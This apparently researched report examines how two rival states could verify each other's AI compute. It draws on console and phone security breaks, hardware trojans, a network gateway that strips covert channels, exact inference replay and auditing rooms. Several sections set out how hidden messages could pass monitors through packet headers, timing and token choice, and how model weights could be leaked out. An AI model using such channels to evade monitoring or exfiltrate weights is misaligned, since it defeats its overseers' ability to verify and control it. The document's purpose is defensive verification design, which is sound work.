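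### Firmware signed for one device

An iPhone needs Apple's permission for each update. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how the phone sends Apple's server the hashes of the software, its permanent chip number and a fresh random number. The server checks that Apple still allows that software, adds the chip number and signs the result. The phone installs the software only if the signature matches both the software and its chip number.

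Nobody can use one phone's authorisation on another phone or reuse an old authorisation. If Apple finds a flaw in an old software version, it stops signing that version, and owners can no longer reinstall it. Apple can therefore block a return to old versions without using up fuses in a rollback counter.

A and B could use the same method without connecting the gateways to the internet. A would carry each gateway's request out on a USB stick and bring back a reply with both signatures. With 200 gateways and a weekly update, each side would sign 200 short files a week. B would know which version it had authorised for each gateway. If a signer secretly approved special firmware, that approval would work on only one gateway.

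The method doesn't force anyone to install an update, because a phone can keep running the version it already has. It also lets the signer withhold updates. Apple says a phone always needs a connection to Apple's servers to update, and a state is unlikely to accept the same dependence on a rival.

### Android phones and Chromebooks

An Android phone's bootloader fully hashes only the small parts of the system, such as the core of the operating system. The phone checks the rest with dm-verity, the block-by-block method that Tinfoil uses for model weights. Chromebooks do the same, and Apple's signed system volume provides a similar protection (Apple, 2026). Checking large storage in blocks is therefore a mature technique, and A and B would mainly have to adapt it to larger files that change more often.

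Google also lets the owners of many of these devices turn the protection off and run other software. Unlocking a phone or putting a Chromebook into developer mode erases the user's data, so a thief can't read it this way. The device then shows a warning every time it starts. A bank's app can also request an attestation that shows whether an Android phone has been unlocked, so the owner can't easily hide the change.

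### Locks that failed

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. The console would run only software signed by Sony, using a method that needs a new random number for each signature. In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same number repeatedly. Each signature gives an equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number. Two signatures that share a random number give two equations with the same two unknowns, so anyone can solve for the private key.

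Sony had sold nearly 50 million consoles by then. It switched to new keys for later software but could not replace the earliest boot code in existing consoles. The mistake was in Sony's signing process, so physical protection on the console could not have prevented it. A and B can avoid this mistake by using a signature method that calculates the number from the message and the private key instead of a random number generator.

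In April 2018, about 13 months after the Nintendo Switch went on sale, two groups published the same flaw in the boot code of its Nvidia processor. Nintendo had already sold almost 18 million consoles, and because the code was read-only, it could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet made. It could still refuse service to owners who used the flaw. The Hacker News reports that Nintendo immediately bans a Switch from its online servers if it detects a pirated game or a modified console.

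Apple had the same problem with iPhones. On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, which exploits the read-only boot code. CERT/CC, a US centre that tracks security flaws, lists the A5 to A11 chips as affected, which Apple used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. According to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019), checkm8 affected hundreds of millions of devices and was the first public exploit of its kind since 2010.

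The next two generations of chips, the A12 and A13, had a different flaw. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the security firm Paradigm Shift published it in June 2026 under the name usbliter8. PhoneArena's *Two more legacy iPhone processors are affected* reports that Apple had corrected the hardware in the A14 and later chips, and that passcodes and encrypted data stay protected on the affected phones.

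The data is safe because the keys are in the Secure Enclave, which the attack does not directly breach. However, Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026) reports Paradigm Shift's warning that the attack gives attackers more indirect ways to reach the enclave. A gateway could likewise keep its keys in a separate chip from the one that handles traffic. A flaw in the traffic chip would then not expose the keys, although altered software could still make the key chip sign a false report.

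Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is the closest case to the gateway's job because it restricted what a GPU could calculate. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said that the driver, chip and firmware checked each other to prevent miners from removing the limiter. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia published a test driver containing internal code that switched the limiter off. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies stayed online and existing cards still accepted it. In May, Nvidia began selling a revised version of the card that needed newer drivers.

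Miners also found ways to avoid detection. By August 2021, one mining program had reached about 70 per cent of full speed on the revised cards, and another reached full speed in May 2022. A and B should expect similar evasion if their gateway tries to detect forbidden work. A whitelist avoids this problem if it covers programs as well as weights.

### The Xbox One's twelve years

Hackers defeated the security of Microsoft's first two consoles. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, blame design mistakes and false economies for most of the attacks. On the original Xbox, a secret key crossed the circuit board unencrypted. A processor with room for the boot code would have cost more, and Microsoft assumed that amateurs couldn't read such a fast connection. The Xbox 360 was much better protected, but hackers found software flaws, disturbed the processor's reset signal and took control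 of the disc drives. Microsoft stopped the reset attacks in the last version of the console by adding random delays, repeated checks and better filtering of the signal.

The designers of the Xbox One, launched in November 2013, treated the owner as the attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a talk by Tony Chen, one of the designers. The designers trusted only the main chip, because an owner could connect a device to any of its pins and imitate any other part. They aimed to make a hack cost more than ten games, or about $600. They did not try to stop someone from altering the inside of the chip, which would cost thousands of dollars.

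Inside the Xbox One's chip, a separate security processor handled all the secrets, and no other part of the chip could read them. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) adds that the keys changed between software versions, so a hacker who broke one version could not decrypt the next. This protection did not extend to the security processor's boot code, which was read-only, so Microsoft could never replace it.

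Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, claimed that hackers had cracked neither the Xbox One nor Sony's PlayStation 4 in almost six years. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because hackers had been running copied games on some of those consoles since early 2018. They had not cracked the Xbox One, though, and a flaw that a researcher published in 2024 in one of its virtual machines did not defeat its main protections. Microsoft patched the flaw.

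The researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot code in 2026, a little over 12 years after the console's launch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes how he defeated about 19 kilobytes of heavily reviewed code by disturbing the chip's voltage. He gained control of the security processor before it checked any signatures and could decrypt all the later firmware. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to study the chip.

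The attack applies to the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as too complex for widespread use. Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, lists protection against this type of attack among the features of the later Xbox One X. More breaks could still follow. On the Xbox 360, hackers used one attack to read protected software and then found bugs in it, according to slides from the University of Arizona.

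| Device | Protection | From launch to public break | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | Signed software | 4 years | Sony reused a number in its signatures | New keys for later software, but existing consoles kept their earliest boot code |
| Nintendo Switch | Secure boot | 13 months | Flaw in read-only boot code | Only in new consoles |
| iPhones with A5 to A11 chips | Secure boot | 2 to 8 years, depending on the model | Flaw in read-only boot code | Only in new chips |
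| iPhones with A12 and A13 chips | Secure boot | 6 to 8 years, depending on the model | Hardware flaw that attackers can exploit during start-up | Only in new chips |
| GeForce RTX 3060 | Mining limiter | Less than 3 weeks | Nvidia published an internal driver | Driver withdrawn, new cards revised |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | Secure boot with a separate security processor | 12 years | Voltage attack on read-only boot code | None for that model |

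The table gives the date of the break described here, but some devices had other flaws. For example, hackers had already broken into the PlayStation 3 by other routes earlier in 2010.

Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, argued that console makers' locks will always eventually fail against someone who has the device. The 2026 break of the Xbox One supports him, but Microsoft had stopped making the console by the end of 2020, so the lock held until after production ended. An AI chip stays useful for advanced work for perhaps four years. If A and B replaced their gateways every five years, a lock as good as the Xbox One's could last long enough, but one like the Switch's would not.

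### From a living room to A's data centre

The Xbox One had to cost a hacker more than $600. In the earlier example, a secret training run was worth $10 billion to A, about 17 million times as much. If A spends F on research and then c on opening each of N gateways, its total cost is

F + N × c

Suppose the research costs $50 million and each gateway costs $20,000 to open. Opening all 200 would cost A $54 million including the research, or about half a per cent of what the secret run is worth. Console makers can concentrate on raising c, because hobbyists often publish their research for free and each owner only has to pay for the last step. A high c isn't enough against A, so B also needs a good chance of finding out.

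Cheap attacks still deserve attention first. Harrison and colleagues examined a leaked US National Security Agency catalogue of spying devices and found that good design could have prevented most of the attacks it describes. They accept that a state might also attack the inside of a chip, but closing the easier routes forces it to use this harder method.

Hobbyists usually publish what they find, while A would keep a break secret, so the times in the table are upper limits. TechSpot calls Gaasedelen's attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, but nobody can rule out an earlier private one. Chips that Apple began selling in 2020 don't have the usbliter8 flaw, yet nobody published it until 2026. Apple may have removed it by accident, but anyone who noticed the difference between the two designs could have exploited the older chips for more than five years.

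Consoles also attract thousands of curious people, and Microsoft learned from their attacks on its first two generations of console before it built the third. Few people would be able to buy a gateway, so fewer would look for its flaws. A and B could partly make up for this by publishing the design, giving sample units to independent researchers and paying people who report flaws.

The small number of gateways makes repairs much easier. Apple couldn't replace the processor in hundreds of millions of phones, but A and B could replace 200 gateways. At $50,000 each, that would cost $10 million. If they kept spares that both sides had already checked and enrolled, they could finish within weeks of learning about an unpatchable flaw.

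B can also inspect a gateway, whereas Microsoft doesn't inspect consoles in people's homes. Inspection helps most against slow attacks. Semiconductor Engineering puts the Xbox One attack's chance of success at about one in 10,000 per attempt, even after a long search for the right settings. If each restart took ten seconds, 10,000 attempts would take about 28 hours. A monitor with its own battery could count the restarts and alert B long before then.

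Inspection helps less against the iPhone flaws. Gizchina reports that usbliter8 needs a cable and takes less than two seconds. An attacker who uses checkm8 keeps control only until the phone restarts, so an inspector the next day might find nothing wrong. A gateway should therefore have no working service port outside its sealed casing.

B also needs to know how much A gains from breaking one device. The PlayStation 3's signing key worked on every console, and the driver that unlocked one RTX 3060 could unlock others. The Switch and iPhone flaws were in every device with the affected chips, but an attacker had to exploit them on one device at a time. A phone's root key unlocks only that phone's data. Giving each gateway its own key limits the damage in the same way, but 200 identical gateways would still have the same unknown flaws.

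### The owner's objection

Critics object that locked hardware mostly serves vendors against the people who bought it, and there is plenty of evidence to support them. According to slides presented at CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, Microsoft locked the original Xbox to prevent copying and cheating, and to stop owners from turning a console it sold at a loss into a cheap PC. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, removed the feature in April 2010, and later settled a lawsuit with US owners. Nvidia announced its mining limiter together with a separate range of cards for miners.

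AI chips could bring the same conflict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how vendors could use hardware controls commercially. Some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of its gaming cards to train AI, and a company that could detect this could make them buy its more expensive chips. The paper also warns that careless design could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

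Unlike an iPhone owner, A would help to design the gateway, hold one of the signing keys and have a veto over the list of models. B's data centres would have the same equipment. The agreement could also forbid the manufacturer from using the gateway to enforce its own commercial restrictions, and A's engineers could check the published firmware for such restrictions.

This answer is convincing for two states of similar power. It is much weaker for a small country that has to accept a foreign lock to buy chips, or for a company in A that never agreed to the treaty. Those owners would need an independent body to hear their complaints and the right to see what the device records about them.

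Another possible answer, modeled on Chromebooks, is to let A unlock any gateway at any time, as long as doing so erases the gateway's signing key. B would notice at the next report. A would keep control of its own property and lose only the ability to break the agreement in secret. This works for a gateway that records or reports, but not for one that must block dangerous models even after A decides to leave the agreement.

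A lock may also last longer if owners can run some of their own software. Members of fail0verflow argued that Sony gave skilled hackers a reason to attack the PlayStation 3 by removing Linux. Slides from the University of Waterloo suggest that many console hackers want to run their own software, and mention that the Xbox One's developer mode allows this without unlocking commercial games. A Hacker News commenter on *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls a Microsoft developer saying the mode was meant to deter hacking.

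The evidence for this is weak, because the Xbox One also had much stronger protection than earlier consoles. Still, it is another reason to leave A's researchers a few unrestricted chips for experiments. The researchers would then have less motive to look for a way around the gateway, although A's intelligence service would still have a motive to do so.

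## Building a gateway when neither side trusts the other's chips

Every gateway described so far contains at least one chip that both A and B have to trust, but someone could have altered that chip before delivery to secretly benefit one side. Another design avoids this problem by giving each side its own processors and letting each side check what the other's processors send.

### How somebody could alter a chip

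A chip's designers often buy ready-made circuits from other companies, a factory turns the layout into silicon, and a packaging plant seals the silicon in its case. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), most chip design companies have no factory and rely on foreign ones, especially for the most advanced chips. Anyone involved in these steps could add a hardware trojan, a hidden change that makes the chip do something its designers did not intend.

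A trojan can be very small. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes A2, an attack in which someone at the factory adds a small analogue circuit to the finished layout of a processor. An ordinary program can later trigger the circuit and take lasting control of the machine's software. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a trojan that other researchers made without adding any circuits. They altered the dopants, the impurities that determine how each transistor conducts, and even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. If a trojan like this made a gateway's random numbers predictable, A could guess its keys. Somebody at the packaging plant could also put a different chip in the approved case.

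In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) compare defences against such attacks and conclude that none is sufficient alone. They recommend combining several and putting the most effort into the chips whose failure would do the most harm. A gateway's security chip would surely be one of these. They also suggest that neutral organisations could verify manufacturing for both sides, using methods that let factories share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

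*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* discusses a problem with taking chips apart. If B's laboratory announces that it found a trojan, the chip that would prove it no longer exists. The laboratory could stop halfway and keep the rest as evidence, but it would then have to prove which chip the fragment came from. The participants in that discussion did not find a protocol that solves this. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, is more optimistic. It argues that a verifiable supply chain is within reach because researchers are already working on the pieces. Even if that is right, A and B would have to wait for somebody to put the pieces together.

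### What an open design settles

The open projects OpenTitan and Caliptra address part of the problem. OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip, while Caliptra is a block that manufacturers can build into a larger chip, such as a server processor. Engineers from A and B could run their own simulations of either design before manufacture and propose changes, instead of relying on a manufacturer's assurances.

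They could still miss something. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can stay undetected until the chip is in use, and that searching for them still takes a lot of skilled work. A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The factory may keep the details of its memory cells and other standard parts secret, and a trojan made with dopants leaves the layout looking exactly like the published one. With Caliptra, the surrounding chip may also be proprietary, so B would have to consider whether that chip could feed Caliptra false information.

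Open designs are therefore most useful for a chip that one side makes for itself. If B builds an OpenTitan chip in a factory it controls, B can be fairly confident in the chip, but A still has no reason to trust it.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it could also reveal how the warhead works. The usual answer is an information barrier, a box that takes the measurements and displays only yes or no. The host country worries that the box might leak the measurements, and the inspector worries that it might show a false yes.

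*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes two such systems. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware whose only job was to analyse a simplified radiation spectrum. According to the working paper, three decades of research produced no jointly trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

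CIVET and TRIS suggest keeping any shared equipment simple and releasing as little as possible. But an AI gateway may have to process hundreds of gigabits a second, and checking the records means rerunning large models. No chip that can do this work is simple enough for both sides to trust. The working paper therefore advises researchers to stop trying to build a chip that both sides trust, and to share only parts that contain no electronics.

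### One packet through the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues apply this idea in their Secure Gateway Device. It sits on the links between A's data centre and the outside world, at a point where A has already removed the encryption that protects data on the internet. Suppose a customer asks a question and A's servers send back part of the answer in a packet. The packet contains the text and a header, which network equipment reads to find the packet's destination and its place among the other packets.

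Several header fields can hold almost any value, so A could hide messages in them. For example, each side of a connection chooses a 32-bit number from which to start counting its data, and four letters would fit in that number. When the data centre opens a connection, it also chooses a port number, which can carry about 15 bits. A customer working with A could also send hidden messages into the data centre. By choosing port 5000 or 5001 for each of 1,000 requests a second, the customer could send more than 10 megabytes a day.

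A component called an active warden overwrites these fields. It sets unused padding to zero, but fields such as a connection's starting number need random values, because predictable ones would help hackers take over connections. A and B generate these values with the same coin-flip protocol that could pick units for inspection. If A's number is 0110 and B's is 1011, the warden uses their XOR, 1101. The two sides prepare the values in advance so that packets don't have to wait. The warden also keeps a table of its changes, about 200 bytes per connection, so that it can translate replies and keep the connection working.

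Packet timing could also carry a message. In 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 small packets, so A could encode about 19 bits just by choosing how many to send. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more information. The device therefore holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, with a set number for each connection and in an order the warden chooses.

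Next, a processor that B trusts hashes the packet's contents together with those of neighbouring packets and sends the hash to B, while the packet goes on to the customer. The processor groups packets because some answers arrive one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model may have only 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, B could hash all 200,000 possibilities and look up the answer. One specialised chip might even guess a likely sequence of six or seven tokens in less than a month. If each hash covers 100 packets, guessing is infeasible.

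### Watching the other side's equipment

A must be sure that B's hash processor sends only hashes. An optical splitter on the fibre to B gives A a copy of everything the processor sends, and A can calculate the same hashes from its own records. The simplest splitters are two glass fibres fused together so that light from one also enters the other. They contain no electronics, and inspectors can check them under a microscope.

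A correct hash could still carry a hidden signal in its timing or the colour of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a device that A controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and sends new light on a fixed schedule. A could use this device to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy to B's processor, which compares it with the original. A and B can check the active warden in the same way, by watching whether it uses the agreed random values.

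Both sides still depend on chips, but neither has to trust the other's. A would notice if a trojan in B's hash processor sent A's secrets to B, because A sees everything that leaves. A trojan in A's forwarding device could not replace a hash unnoticed, because B's processor reads the result.

In April 2026, the device was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues had written a software simulation that processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times too slow for one 100-gigabit link. Other researchers had already built a high-speed active warden from a programmable network switch, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of specialised network devices to record trades. A programmable chip that costs about $4,000 can also hash data quickly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The combination remains untested, including how the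 two sides would raise an alarm that neither could suppress or fake.

Storage looks manageable. By the paper's calculation, A would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

### The leak in the answers themselves

The device can't rewrite the text of the answers without changing the service, so A could hide a message there. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one using a random number. A later replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, so it accepts a few other tokens too, and A can encode a message by choosing which of them to send.

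Cankaya and colleagues use an estimate of 0.1 hidden bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak is

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40,000,000 bits a second

At 40 megabits a second, A could copy a one-terabyte model out of the building in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and every answer carries part of the model. Kezins (2026) warns in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that the estimate also assumes ordinary prompts, and that the leak could otherwise be about twice as large.

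The other channels are much smaller. A could cut off an answer at a chosen word and blame a hardware fault, but at normal fault rates this would leak only about a kilobit a day. Reducing the leak in the answers is therefore the most important improvement to the design.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

The rounding differences arise because GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects the rounded result. With three-digit arithmetic, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. If B's replay used the same order as A's original calculation, it would produce exactly the same result and the check would need no tolerance.

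*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether this works with ordinary AI software on Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs gave identical results, bit for bit, as long as the type of GPU, software, number format, division of the model between GPUs and batch size (how many requests the GPU processes together) stayed the same. Two cards of the same type from different cloud companies also gave identical results. The exception was some software for compressed models, in which parallel calculations added their results in whatever order they finished.

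Most of these conditions stay the same while a service is running, but A would have to record the batch size each time the model processes a batch, which adds one number per batch. A and B should also jointly choose the random numbers used to pick tokens. Otherwise, A could try many and keep the one that produced an answer containing its message.

B's side might not need Nvidia hardware for the replay. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. For one function, it looks up the GPU's exact result in a 4-gigabyte table that covers every possible 32-bit input. Most of the tests covered single parts of a model with 4 billion weights, but he also checked a full pass through all 36 layers. The program is a proof of concept, and he has not yet made it fast.

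Exact replay could also expose hidden work. If A said a GPU was processing four requests but added a fifth, the last digits of the other answers would often change. B could not rely on this, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. When the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference.

A could instead use software that always adds in the same order. An early version reduced a system's speed by about 20 per cent, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2026 that its own version had little effect on speed. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces fractions with whole numbers, so the order of addition no longer matters and different machines produce identical results. That would make replay simpler, but A would have to convert its models.

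These tests cover only finished models. To make training checkable too, A would have to save the weights often enough for B's side to repeat a short stretch of the run, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A training run can also involve thousands of GPUs, and the replay would have to reproduce their calculations in the right order.

### Three processors in one room

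Replaying an answer requires A's model and the customer's question, neither of which B should see. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes replaying answers in an auditing environment inside A's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building. The environment contains three small clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third country. Their only connections to the outside are closely watched optical links.

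To check whether A used a model on the whitelist, the two sides could proceed as follows:

1. B picks one of its stored hashes at random and sends it in over a one-way link.
2. A supplies the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
3. Each cluster hashes the traffic and compares the result with B's hash. It also hashes the weights and looks for them on the whitelist.
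4. Each cluster reruns the model on the same question and compares the answer with the one in the recorded traffic.
5. If all three clusters reach the same verdict, a short result goes to both A and B.

If A can't produce data that matches the hash, it fails the check immediately. If the data matches but the replay gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, since the cause might be a fault or a false record. If the clusters disagree, no result leaves the room and a separate investigation begins.

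Each cluster needs powerful GPUs, which its owner may not trust. The working paper therefore proposes pairing them with a small, simple controller. The controller gives the GPUs the question but not the answer that A recorded, then compares the two answers itself. A GPU with a trojan can't fake a match because it never receives A's answer.

The auditing environment is also where A's secrets are most at risk. B's cluster can run complex programs and has A's model in its memory, so even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might contain only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But a country with 20 monitored sites would need 20 such rooms, or a secure way to move the data to fewer rooms.

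A zero-knowledge proof, which lets A prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could eventually replace the room. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take 100 GPUs about seven hours. That is practical for random sampling, but current systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation and can't reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly.

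### The whitelist as a check after the event

In this design, B learns only afterwards whether a sample of A's answers came from listed models. The whitelist no longer prevents unlisted models from running. Sampling works well against regular cheating, which a few thousand random checks would probably expose.

Random checking is poor at catching a single dangerous use. Suppose A's data centre gives a billion answers a month, and one of them comes from an unlisted model that helps design a weapon. The chance that 3,000 checks include that answer is about one in 330,000, and even if they do, the damage may already be done. B would need a gateway that blocks the model, or some reason to look at that particular hash.

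Very short answers are weak evidence too, because many models would answer "yes" to the same question. A could strengthen the record by also committing to some of the numbers the model calculated along the way, since another model would be very unlikely to produce the same ones.

Keeping the records lets B check them again later. If researchers discover in two years that a listed model had a hidden ability, the auditing environment could search old answers for signs that somebody used it. To cheat undetected, A would have to evade future tests as well as current ones.

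The check also covers only work whose results leave through the gateway. A could run a secret model inside the building and send out a short conclusion by another route. So B would still have to account for the GPUs' total work and search for stray signals, including on the power lines. The design doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, either.

### Hardware that the design still needs

A gateway built without jointly trusted chips still needs hardware security. B's hash processor needs a private signing key, or A could replace the processor with a device that hashes invented traffic. A PUF could protect that key while the processor is in storage. The small controllers in the auditing environment need secure boot and should accept only programs that both sides have signed. The cables, splitters and one-way links need seals, cameras and guards.

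Each side also needs chips that it can trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* counts any chip that a country did not make and assemble at home as untrusted, and warns that a secure supply chain takes years to build. Even the part that turns light from a fibre into data contains a complex processor. A country without its own chip industry would have to rely on an ally.

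The task is easier for the gateway than for an AI chip, though, because hashing doesn't require the latest technology. Cankaya and colleagues cite a speed of 34 gigabits a second for one hashing circuit on a type of programmable chip that is more than ten years old. Another advantage of programmable chips is that their owner loads the circuit after manufacture, so an attacker at the factory can't know in advance which part to sabotage.

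### Comparison with the guarantee processor

The FlexHEG design puts a monitor beside each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as a way to make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. The Secure Gateway Device provides evidence only about past behaviour.

| | Secure Gateway Device and auditing environment | Guarantee processor |
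|---|---|---|
| Trust | Each side trusts its own processors, and both inspect the optical parts | Both sides trust the same processor, after checking its design and samples |
| Speed of deployment | Weeks or months to install, once somebody has built and tested it | Two to four years for a complete retrofit, longer inside new chips |
| Blocking | None, only a check afterwards | Can stop a forbidden workload before it runs |
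| Confidentiality | B receives hashes and short verdicts, but B's equipment handles A's data in the auditing room | Data can stay on the device, which sends B a signed certificate |
| Physical guarding | The whole monitored area, its cables and the auditing room | An enclosure around each chip or group of chips |

The network design seems the better choice for two rival states that want evidence soon. It needs no new AI chips, and a hidden flaw in one side's processor doesn't automatically compromise the other side. Its main technical weakness is that information can leak through the answers, but this seems easier to reduce than the risk of a trojan in a shared chip.

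The guarantee processor is better if the agreement must stop certain models from running at all. It would also help with large training runs, which a gateway on the building's network link mostly can't observe. But B would rely on a chip that A may have helped to design, and A would give that chip the power to stop its data centre.

A and B could eventually use both guarantee processors and a gateway. If a trojan made a guarantee processor approve an unlisted model, that model's answers would still leave through the gateway, and a replay could show that they did not come from the model A had declared.
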